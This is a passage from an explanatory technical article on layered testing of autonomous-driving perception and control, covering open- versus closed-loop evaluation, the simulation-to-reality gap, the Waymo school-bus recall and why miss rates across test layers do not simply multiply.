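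If one image in 1,000 causes a false alarm, a camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72 false alarms an hour. The module test cannot show how many of them would make the car brake, because that depends on the tracking and braking logic.

### Adding the tracking and braking logic

In a subsystem test, testers feed a sequence of images through the detector, the tracking logic and the braking logic, and check that the braking command arrives while the pedestrian is at least 15 m away.

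Suppose the tracking logic ignores a pedestrian until the detector has found them in three images in a row. This rule removes false alarms that last one or two images. But if the detector repeatedly finds a pedestrian in two images and misses the pedestrian in the third, the car never brakes, although the detection rate is 67%. A detector that finds the pedestrian in three images and misses the pedestrian in the next three has a rate of only 50%, but it triggers the brakes at the third image.

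Subsystem tests also reveal mismatches between parts that work correctly on their own. Suppose the detector reports distances from the camera, which sits 2 m behind the front bumper, and the braking logic treats them as distances from the bumper. If the logic brakes at a reported 15 m, the car has only 13 m left and hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s. Moghadam and colleagues compare model testing to unit testing in ordinary software, and describe integration testing as looking for problems that emerge once the model is part of the system.

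When a subsystem test fails, the tester can replace the detector's output with the true positions and repeat the test. If the braking command now arrives on time, the detector's errors contributed to the delay. If it is still late, the tracking or braking logic has a fault.

| Test | Faults it can isolate | Faults it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, on labelled images | Misses and false alarms at particular distances, in particular light or with particular clothing; badly placed boxes | Mismatched units or reference points, late commands, pedestrians lost by the tracking logic |
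| Detector with tracking and braking logic, on recorded images | Those mismatches, delays and lost pedestrians | Effects of the car's own braking, conflicts with planning or steering, reactions of other road users |

When the car brakes, its nose dips and the camera tilts with it. A recording made at constant speed doesn't include images from the tilted camera. Testers can close the loop by adding a simple model of the car, but they then need a simulator to produce the images.

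### Why a good score can come before a crash

A module score gives every missed pedestrian the same weight, whether that person is walking away on the pavement or standing in the car's lane.

The score also doesn't reflect the order of errors. Order matters in detection, where clustered misses are far more dangerous than scattered ones, and it matters in steering too. Suppose a steering network points the example car 1° too far left in every image. The car drifts 26 cm a second and is 1 m off course in under four seconds. If the error alternates between left and right, the average error is still 1°, but the car moves only about 1.3 cm from side to side.

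Once the car has drifted, its camera images show the road from a position that the human driver rarely occupied in the recordings. The network was trained on few such images, so its next errors may be larger and take the car further off course. An open-loop test on the recordings contains none of the images that the drifting car would record.

Open-loop scores can also understate how well a planner drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that they often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a parked van with more room than the human driver left. The survey adds that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator, so when the two tests disagree, the open-loop result is not always the wrong one.

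### Early comparisons

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives at several stages of training, then had it drive 25 routes. Among the better half of the networks, in a town and weather they had not trained on, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed routes had a magnitude of only 0.39. Leaving out the worse half probably lowered this figure, but the better half contains the networks a developer would choose between.

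Two networks with similar steering errors drove very differently. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. Steering error was also a poor basis for choosing a training method. In 12 comparisons of two to four options each, the network with the lowest squared error drove best in six, and choosing at random would have picked the best one four or five times.

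Better test data raised the correlation considerably, to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances and the recovery from them, and to 0.77 when they included images from two extra cameras turned 30° to the sides. These images resemble the forward view from a car that is off course, which supports the explanation that ordinary recordings lack such situations.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compared open-loop and closed-loop test verdicts for two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios in a commercial simulator. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre. The verdicts differed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and each time the network passed the open-loop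 test but failed the closed-loop one. In one scenario, the steering error never reached 1°, but the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda.

| Network | Closed-loop failures | Also failed open-loop | Failed open-loop only |
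|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 1 |

The open-loop test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures, or two thirds. Of the 76 failures it found, 74 were also closed-loop failures, but a high overlap was likely anyway because the networks failed 83% of all closed-loop runs.

The 2.5° limit explains part of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it by calculating that a car travelling at 30 km/h with a steady error of 2.5° drifts 1 m in 2.7 s. By the same calculation, a steady error of 1° causes a 1 m drift in about 7 s, so a network can pass the open-loop test and still leave its lane in a longer scenario.

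They also looked for conditions, such as types of road or weather, in which the two tests would reliably agree, so that testers could skip some simulations. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

### A replication with a different result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the 2019 comparison and disputed its main conclusion. They objected that averaging the error over a whole scenario can hide a few seconds of bad steering, and that the "correct" steering angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed its own path, so its images differed from the network's.

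They retrained the networks Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car and its simulated twin, and caused failures by degrading the camera images, for example with blur or fog. For each failure, they measured the steering error only in the 3 s before the car left the road, using the angle from the most similar training image as the correct one. For each network and setting, they compared 18 failures with 18 samples of normal driving.

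In simulation, the open-loop and closed-loop verdicts agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car they agreed in 83% and 86%, and most disagreements were false alarms, in which the network steered differently from the human driver but stayed on the road. When Stocco and colleagues instead averaged the error over whole scenarios, as the original study had, the open-loop test missed roughly half of the simulated failures, although the figures in their text and table conflict.

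The replication shows that averaging matters greatly, but it does not show that a module test can replace a closed-loop one. A tester can select the 3 s before a failure only after a closed-loop run has produced that failure. The images from those 3 s also come from the network's own driving, so they include off-course views that ordinary recordings lack. The replication is therefore good evidence that module errors can explain a failure afterwards, but much weaker evidence that a test on recorded images would have predicted it. Degraded images probably also cause larger, more sudden errors than the slow drift in the original study.

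### The newest results

Wang and colleagues found that newer open-loop scores for end-to-end driving systems agree closely with closed-loop driving. Most of this agreement comes from the part of the score that measures progress along the route, which alone had a rank correlation of 0.83. The collision part reached only 0.45, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. An open-loop score can therefore rank driving systems well without measuring their safety well.

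Wang and colleagues suggest that small losses of progress grow in closed loop. A car that drives slightly too slowly for 4 s loses about 2% of its progress score, but on a full route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They did not test this explanation. They also cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures were regularly related within one family of networks, but not across families. A developer comparing versions of a single design might therefore expect open-loop error to predict closed-loop failures reliably.

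*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives reason for caution. Cowling trained four kinds of network to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 human demonstrations. Cowling measured how much each network's movements differed from those in 25 other demonstrations, then ran 82 trained versions on the real arm in 930 attempts.

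Within each kind of network, those with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of demonstrations alone was enough to explain this link. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which ones worked better. Developers face a similar problem when they train a detector several times on the same images and must pick one version.

Across the different kinds of network, the ranking by success was almost the reverse of the ranking by test error. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position. This failure cannot occur in the test data because the demonstrator always moved the arm. When Cowling removed the idle time at the start of the demonstrations and retrained four of these networks, successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

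The reversal arises partly because Cowling scored one kind of network over the next 24 steps and another over the next 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two other kinds, both scored over 50 steps, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and very different success rates (38% and 73%). When only attempts in which the arm started moving are counted, their success rates were 71% and 73%. The error was a fair guide to how well the arm moved once it had started, but it didn't predict whether the arm would start.

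These results come from one task and one arm, but Cowling mentions a similar problem in driving. Networks trained on recordings in which stopped cars usually stay stopped can fail to get the car moving again. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) also found almost no correlation (0.08) between the standard open-loop error and a robot's success at inserting objects.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

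Testers can weight each perception error by how much it changes the car's next action. For the pedestrian detector, they run the braking logic twice on each image, once with the true positions and once with the detector's output, and compare the commands. Suppose the logic demands the deceleration that would stop the car just short of the pedestrian, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. At 15 m/s, the weights would be:

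| Error in one image | Plain count of misses | Change in demanded deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in the lane at 22.5 m | 1 | 5.0 m/s² |
| Misses a pedestrian in the lane at 40 m | 1 | 2.8 m/s² |
| Misses a pedestrian walking away on the pavement | 1 | 0 |
| Places a pedestrian at 25.5 m instead of 22.5 m | 0 | 0.6 m/s² |

This measure depends on the braking logic being right. If the logic wrongly ignores pedestrians at the kerb, failing to detect one there doesn't change any command, so the error gets a weight of zero. The measure is also calculated one image at a time, so testers still have to check for clusters of errors.

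Evidence is mixed on whether weighting errors predicts failures better, and it comes from steering and robot movement rather than detection. Codevilla and colleagues weighted steering errors by the car's speed and also added them up over successive steps. Neither change improved on the plain absolute error, which had a correlation of 0.61 with driving success. Checking only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.65.

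Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Critical Interval MSE* by counting errors only at decisive moments. An AI model marks as decisive the parts of each demonstration in which the robot handles an object, works precisely near a target or does something visibly difficult. The measure also allows for small differences in timing and applies the same smoothing as the robot's own software.

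Across 27 robot-control networks in simulation, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. A perfect measure would reach −1, because lower error should mean more success. Among five networks that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (+0.90), while the new measure ranked them mostly correctly (−0.70). These results are encouraging, though some of the gain may come from the timing and smoothing adjustments. The method would not have revealed the motionless arm in Cowling's study, because it can only select from moments in the demonstrations.

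### What module tests are good for

Module tests are fast enough to run after every retraining. A detector that needs 0.05 s per image can process 10,000 images in just over eight minutes, whereas Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20–30 minutes to simulate a single scenario. Because the images stay the same, a lower score usually means that the detector has got worse, and the breakdown by distance and light shows where. A poor result can also make a simulation campaign unnecessary, because a car whose detector misses most pedestrians at 22.5 m is unlikely to pass.

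Module and subsystem tests can also make closed-loop failures repeatable. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo's planning module in *DeFT*. In one scenario, the car turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit another vehicle in 4 of 20 runs. The planner always produces the same output from the same input, but in a real-time simulation, messages from other modules reach it at slightly different times in each run.

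Their tool records these messages during a full simulation, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and replays them to the planner alone. The resulting module tests reliably reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

Huai and colleagues tested a planner, but testers can use the same idea for a detector by saving the images from a failed closed-loop run and adding them to the module test. The saved images show situations the car's own behaviour led to, and the results with side cameras suggest that such images make a module score more informative. If a retrained detector still misses the pedestrian in them, engineers can reject it within seconds. If it finds the pedestrian, engineers must rerun the scenario in closed loop, because the car will now brake earlier and its later images will differ from the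 saved ones.

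## What hardware and field tests find that simulation misses

A retrained detector that passes its closed-loop rerun has passed only in a simulator, which approximates the street, the camera and the brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two errors that this reality gap can cause: false confidence, when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and false alarms, when the reverse happens and engineers look for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

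### When a difference changes the verdict

Many differences between a simulator and reality have no effect on a particular test. Suppose the example car brakes at 7.5 m/s² in simulation but only 7 m/s² on the road. The real car then needs 23.6 m to stop instead of 22.5 m. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 30 m, both cars stop in time. If it finds the pedestrian at 23 m, the simulated car stops with half a metre to spare, while the real one hits the pedestrian at about 2.8 m/s.

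To measure how often verdicts change, testers run matched tests, in which the same driving software faces the same scenario and pass criterion in simulation and physically. Results for 1,000 scenarios might look like this:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 960 | 20 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 8 (false alarms) | 12 |

The verdicts agree in 97.2% of these scenarios, but 20 of the 32 real failures are among the simulated passes, where nobody is looking for them. Because there are so many passes, even a 2% error rate among them can mean that simulation misses more failures than it catches. A single agreement figure is therefore much less useful than all four counts.

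### A golf cart in two test environments

The TIGARS project, run by the consultancy Adelard with British and Japanese partners, tested its self-driving golf cart in two different ways. The cart used the YOLO network to recognise objects. It measured distances with lidar and with a stereo camera, which compares two slightly offset images. It was supposed to slow down as it approached a vehicle and stop if the vehicle came within a safety distance.

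Bloomfield and colleagues tested the cart both in ViViD, a fully virtual environment, and in a laboratory, where it drove on rollers in front of printed panels showing a car or a person. The simulated lidar was too slow at full detail, so they kept only the part of its field within 15° of straight ahead, which they considered acceptable because none of the virtual test cases needed the rest. The set-up still lost about three seconds in every minute and varied in its timing, so if a test result changed after a software change, the team could not assume that the software was responsible.

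In the laboratory, the cart reached its target speed and held it when nothing was in the way. With the printed car in front of it, YOLO often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because the picture had a wide white border. It often guessed "car" as well, but with lower confidence. It also mistook some laboratory equipment for a "fridge". The team suggested printing the car on a road background, which would correct the test, or removing "bed" from the network's possible answers, which would change the detector and prevent only that error.

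The cart also braked unnecessarily. When an object stood still at a safe distance, the measured distance varied between successive images and sometimes fell below the safety limit. A single low value was enough to trigger the brakes, and the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped. Nobody had documented this behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed braking only after several consecutive brake signals. However, if the example car needed brake signals from three images in a row instead of one, it would start braking 0.1 s later and 1.5 m closer to the pedestrian.

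Another fault was that the lidar, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, but the cart stopped much later than the lidar log indicated it should have.

Three of these problems appeared only in the laboratory: the low detection rate for vehicles, the forced stop after a brake signal, and the missed obstacles in the blind spot. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute them to bought-in equipment that did not behave as the team had assumed, whereas the virtual tests focused on the control algorithm. The narrowed lidar field may also have made the blind-spot problem harder to find in ViViD.

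However, the laboratory introduced errors of its own. The room was small, so the team scaled down the distances and speeds, which affected the timing of the cart's responses. The vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances in the cart's specification, but their measurements varied widely at the shorter ones. The laboratory conditions may therefore have caused some of the unnecessary braking.

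Scaling can also cause false confidence. If testers reduce the example car's speed and its 22.5 m stopping distance to a fifth, it approaches at 3 m/s and has 4.5 m in which to stop. Braking takes only 0.6 m, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. The remaining 3.9 m allow a delay of 1.3 s, compared with half a second on the street, so a car that reacts far too slowly for the street could pass the scaled test.

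Bloomfield and colleagues describe their findings without counting runs, so the study gives no rate of agreement. It does show that physical tests need checking as much as simulators do. They found so many problems with the test equipment that they doubted even the results they had expected.

### Twenty-three runs on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) provide counts from a matched study with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car was a Lincoln saloon controlled by Apollo, the open-source driving program. The researchers built a virtual copy of a Californian test track from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation.

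In 2% of 1,294 simulations, the car broke the rule that its centre must stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform moved a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
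| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%). Of the 15 runs that should have been safe, one was not. If those 15 runs were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing one or no such failures even if the true false-confidence rate, the share of supposedly safe runs that turn out unsafe, were 28%. The runs were repeats of only five cases, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent runs would be.

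In the one false pass, a near miss, the car's centre came within 1.94 m of the dummy's, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Accepting only simulated distances above 5.9 m would have rejected this case, but also 12 safe track runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend considering stricter limits where false confidence is the more serious error, provided testers also report the extra false alarms.

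Some of the disagreement came from the way the team ran the tests. Staff had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown, and in one case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. The team therefore took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. On a combined measure of differences in position and timing, the repeated simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 on average, but from the real run by 0.9 to 1.4, so better timing had not closed the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model the effect of a slight slope.

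The recordings suggest why the six unsafe runs occurred. In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four runs, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first, and in another Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A test of the detector alone would have missed most of these failures.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the track tests and another half a day for about 25 runs. Because track testing takes this much work, simulation is useful for choosing tests even when its results are imperfect. If 2% of all cases were unsafe on the track as well, 23 randomly chosen runs would have a 37% chance of including a failure. Fremont and colleagues chose eight cases because they had failed in simulation, and five of them also failed on the track.

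### Small cars with altered images

Scaled cars are cheap enough for hundreds of physical runs. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, an 11 m track and virtual copies of both. They tested three steering networks while altering the camera images with 19 effects, such as fog and blur, at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of physical and virtual one-lap tests. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early the failure occurred.

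The score was the same in both environments in 58% of pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Counting only passes and failures, the results agreed in roughly 85% of pairs, an estimate based on published totals that do not match exactly. But the physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. Only about 9% of simulated failures were false alarms.

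Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation had a particularly strong effect. Under these changes, the car stayed on the track in 18 of 45 simulated tests but only 7 of 45 physical ones. Testing a pedestrian detector at dusk only in simulation may therefore miss failures, although the small car's camera and networks are much simpler than a pedestrian detector's.

The results were different for image patterns designed to make the car steer the wrong way. In 36 pairs of tests, the effect was never worse in reality than in simulation, and in 16 pairs it was milder. One network failed in 8 of 12 simulated tests but in none of the 12 physical ones. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can examine such attacks in simulation alone. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing failures, but engineers would get many false alarms. The team added the patterns digitally to the camera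 images, so the result may not apply to patterns printed on a sign or road.

The team trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the two cars ran networks with different weights. Some disagreements may therefore come from the training rather than the simulator.

Even so, the simulated runs helped identify which passes to check physically. Stocco and colleagues measured how much a network's steering varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. Rechecking only the passes with above-median variation would have required 42 physical tests instead of 86 and revealed 21 of the 25 failures. In the four failures this would have missed, the car left the track and did not recover.

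### A proof that did not hold in the corridor

More simulation would not have prevented the failures in another small-car study. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer a racing car through corridors using lidar. For ten of the networks, a proof tool established that the car in the mathematical model could not hit a wall from any starting position within a 20 cm range. A sampling gap therefore could not explain a crash from one of those positions.

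The team then ran each network ten times in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Of the 100 runs, 90 were safe with most reflective surfaces covered, but only 64 were safe with them uncovered. In the model, every laser beam returned from the nearest wall, but in the real corridor shiny surfaces deflected some beams, so the lidar readings showed open space where there was a wall.

Once the team knew the cause, they produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five random beams near the corner. A network that had crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered corridor was safe in 24% of these simulations. Two networks that had been safe in nine of ten real runs were safe in 75% and 83%. The team could now use the improved simulator to test networks for this problem, but they could not train one that coped with the missing beams.

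### Which faults a simple simulator can show

Some faults never appear in a simulator because it leaves out their cause. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone fault that affected about one take-off in seven for several months but never occurred in the simulator. Twenty real take-offs would have had a 95% chance of showing it at least once. In another drone study, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), field tests reproduced four of six faults found in simulation. The other two involved virtual flight boundaries and emergency actions, which the simulator represented inaccurately.

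Other researchers are more optimistic about simulation. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), a survey of robotics developers, cites evidence that simulators with little physical detail are a cheap and effective way to find many bugs. One developer wanted physics that could be simple for trying out an idea and more detailed for validation. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a collection of real faults in robot software, relies on earlier work showing that low-detail simulators can reveal most real navigation bugs.

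These findings are compatible with the matched tests because they concern faults that people had already found. An engineer who knows about a bug knows what the simulator must contain to reproduce it. Many of the bugs are also errors in conventional code. A program that turns left when it should turn right will do so even if the simulated walls are plain grey blocks, but a pedestrian detector may fail only with a particular texture or light. *RoboBugBench* acknowledges that nobody has measured whether its simulated verdicts hold on real robots.

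Some known bugs also appear only under special conditions. *Avis* (2021) examined 44 sensor bugs in drones and found that 47% were reproducible with default environment and hardware settings. Others needed wind, humidity or a new type of aircraft. A simple simulator is therefore a good place to begin, especially for planning and control software, but finding no bugs there is weak evidence that a camera or lidar will work properly.

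### What 235 studies measured

The matched studies above are small, and there are few others like them. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a mapping study of 235 peer-reviewed papers on the reality gap in automated driving. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap, and 132 compared simulation directly with reality. But only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system had to hand over control.

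Far more studies compared sensor data or perception (107) or vehicle behaviour, such as speed or path (96). These comparisons help engineers improve a simulator but do not measure how often its verdicts are wrong. A more realistic image may not change how the car behaves, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time to avoid a pedestrian.

Outsiders can rarely calculate the missing rates, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of verdicts and separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. Their review covers only peer-reviewed work since 2018, so companies may well have better unpublished evidence.

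Comparing simulation with real-world tests is more urgent when the simulator is learned. A network can reproduce recorded drives accurately and still generate wrong images when the car departs from the recorded drive, for instance by braking earlier than the original driver did. For a simulator like Waymo's, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking how it renders new viewpoints, how other road users react, and whether the camera and lidar data agree.

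### School buses and Waymo

Driving on public roads can reveal failures that remain after extensive simulation and track testing. In 2025, for example, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing.

The cars had usually responded to the school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained that cars that had stopped or were stopping sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its sign. The report also mentions features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, so two sensible behaviours, stopping for the bus and staying out of the way, may have conflicted.

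A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this fault. The pass criterion has to require the car to stop whenever the signals are active and stay stopped until they end. It is not publicly clear whether Waymo's simulations lacked such a criterion, lacked the right scenarios or represented the buses inaccurately, though only the last would be a reality gap.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated them all by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations that November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district wrote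 that in one case a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

Waymo had also run a physical test of the failure. An article on the Oregon Legislature's website describes a four-hour trial in a car park with two Waymo cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers. The official who provided the buses said there were "another two or three violations" after the trial. Using different buses made sense if the cars had trouble recognising the signals, but a car park may lack the traffic and junctions that make a stopped car move off. A short trial can also miss an occasional fault. If a car failed at one bus in 100, it would pass all 50 of 50 staged encounters about 61% of the time.

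In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Later changes may have worked, but citations do not record every violation, and school buses are less common during the summer holidays. To judge the repair, testers would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

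The company's overall safety record does not resolve the question either. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a recurring fault in an uncommon situation, especially if most violations do not end in a crash.

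A field failure is most useful when engineers turn it into a set of related tests. For the school buses, they could start with the recorded drives and vary the type of bus, the length of the stop, the traffic behind the car and the movements of the children. They would first check that the old software fails in these simulations as it did on the road. If it does not, the simulator is missing something that contributed to the failure, and a pass by the new software would be little evidence that the fault was fixed. They could then repeat selected cases with real buses on a closed road.

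Engineers also need to keep these tests for later updates. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall applied to software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Retraining can also introduce errors. In a TIGARS experiment with a network that detects cyberattacks, retraining raised accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but of about 170,600 test items, the network got 784 wrong that it had previously classified correctly.

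## Combining the layers into one judgement

A developer who has retrained a detector must decide which tests to repeat, and then whether the results are good enough to put the car on the road. The results come from module tests, subsystem tests, simulations and physical tests, which measure different things and miss different faults. Running the tests in a sensible order is fairly straightforward, but combining their results into one judgement is much harder.

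### A layered procedure

The developer starts by assigning each requirement to the cheapest layer that can test it. A layer is suitable only if it includes everything that could make the car break the requirement. For the example car, the assignment could look like this:

| Requirement | Cheapest suitable layer | Why a cheaper layer is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds 99% of pedestrians at 20–30 m at dusk | Module test | No layer is cheaper |
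| The braking command comes while the pedestrian is at least 15 m away | Subsystem test | The tracking logic can add a delay |
| The car stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van | Whole-system simulation | The car's own braking changes what the camera records |
| The detector processes each image within 0.05 s | Hardware-in-the-loop test | A desktop computer runs at a different speed |
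| The car brakes from 15 m/s to a standstill within 15 m on a wet road | Track test | A simulated road has only the grip that engineers give it |

Lower cost is one reason to start with virtual tests. Another, which Bloomfield and colleagues point out, is that engineers can monitor every part of a virtual test and so find the source of a fault more easily. Track and road tests have real inputs, including ones that nobody anticipated, but they are hard to repeat and the faults they reveal are hard to trace.

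Next, the developer sets conditions for moving up a layer. The detector might have to reach its detection rate in every band of distance and light, and engineers might have to review each pedestrian that the old version found and the new one misses. For simulation, the condition might be 3,000 random runs without a collision, plus a pass in every scenario based on an earlier failure. The developer has to write these conditions down before the tests and keep to them, which the SMIRK team did not do with its limit on repeated misses.

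Meeting a condition means little if the layer's results are unreliable, so testers repeat a sample of its tests at the next layer. The sample should include some narrow passes, which are the most likely to turn into failures. It should also include tests picked at random from all the passes, because otherwise testers cannot estimate how often a pass is wrong. If 2% of simulated passes fail on the track, 149 random track runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. Those runs would take three days at the pace of the Californian track study, which was about 25 runs per half day.

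After a failure in the field, engineers return to the lower layers of testing. Suppose the car brakes late for a pedestrian under an umbrella. Engineers add the images saved from the incident to the module test and a parameter for umbrellas to the scenario list. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of those images, the fault is probably in the tracking, the braking logic or the timing, and the new test belongs in a higher layer.

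### What to rerun after a change

After retraining, the old results describe a component that no longer exists. Other changes invalidate less.

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The detector's training | All module and subsystem tests, the back-to-back test of the converted network, every simulated scenario that depends on detection, and a sample of track tests |
| Only the number format or the processor | The back-to-back test, hardware-in-the-loop tests and the scenarios that the car passed narrowly |
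| The braking logic | Its own tests, the subsystem tests, closed-loop simulations and a sample of track tests |
| The simulator | A sample of earlier passes and failures, and the comparison with physical runs |
| The operating conditions, for example to include snow | The whole procedure for the new conditions, and a sample of tests for the old ones |

Tests of the brakes and tests of the braking logic on true positions remain valid after retraining. The measured agreement between simulation and track is less certain, because the new network may react to a detail of the simulated images that did not affect the old one. Retraining therefore calls for some new track tests even if the car and the simulator are unchanged.

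Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests, which check that a new version performs at least as well as the old one. As with quantisation, an equal average is not enough. They also suggest releasing an update to a few vehicles first, because the full effect of retraining is hard to predict. If 50 cars with safety drivers each meet 20 pedestrians a day, they collect 3,000 encounters in three days, but if all three days are sunny, none of those encounters test the update in rain. The developer also has to check that the two versions interact safely while both are on the road. Delaying an update is also risky if the old version has a serious flaw.

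### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose module tests, simulation and track tests each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, only 0.1³, or one fault in 1,000, gets past all three layers. But suppose testers at every layer use the same scenario list, and one fault in ten shows up only in situations missing from it, such as pedestrians with umbrellas. Then every layer misses the same faults, and one in ten remains undetected.

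Real cases usually fall between these extremes, but even a small overlap has a large effect. In the table, each layer misses 10% of all faults, and their misses are independent among the faults that the list can reveal.

| Faults that the shared list cannot reveal | Faults that all three layers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the second row, a fourth layer that used the same list would reduce the missed faults only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Adding new situations to the list would probably help more.

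Layers can also share the same pass criterion, the same human labels, or the same small catalogue of pedestrian figures in a simulator. If the shared criterion for school buses only covers the car's behaviour until it stops, no layer will detect that the car drives off too early.

The same problem arises with redundant sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. If the detectors' errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15²). Bloomfield and colleagues ask for test results that show this independence, and for more care when two algorithms use the same images. Fog, for instance, could make both detectors miss the same vehicle.

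Testers can measure some of the dependence between layers by inserting known faults, such as a delay in the detector's output, and recording which layers reveal each one. If each layer misses 10 of 100 inserted faults and the misses are independent, all three layers will miss an average of 0.1 faults in common. If all three miss the same five faults, they share a weakness. However, testers can only insert faults they have thought of, so this check is unlikely to reveal that every layer omits a case nobody considered, such as people carrying umbrellas.

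Taking each layer's scenarios from a different source reduces the overlap. For example, testers could base the simulations on regulations and the track tests on crash reports. But to measure how well a simulator predicts reality, they have to run the same scenarios in simulation and in physical tests. They therefore need to divide their limited physical runs between repeating simulated scenarios and trying new ones.

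### Correcting simulation with matched runs

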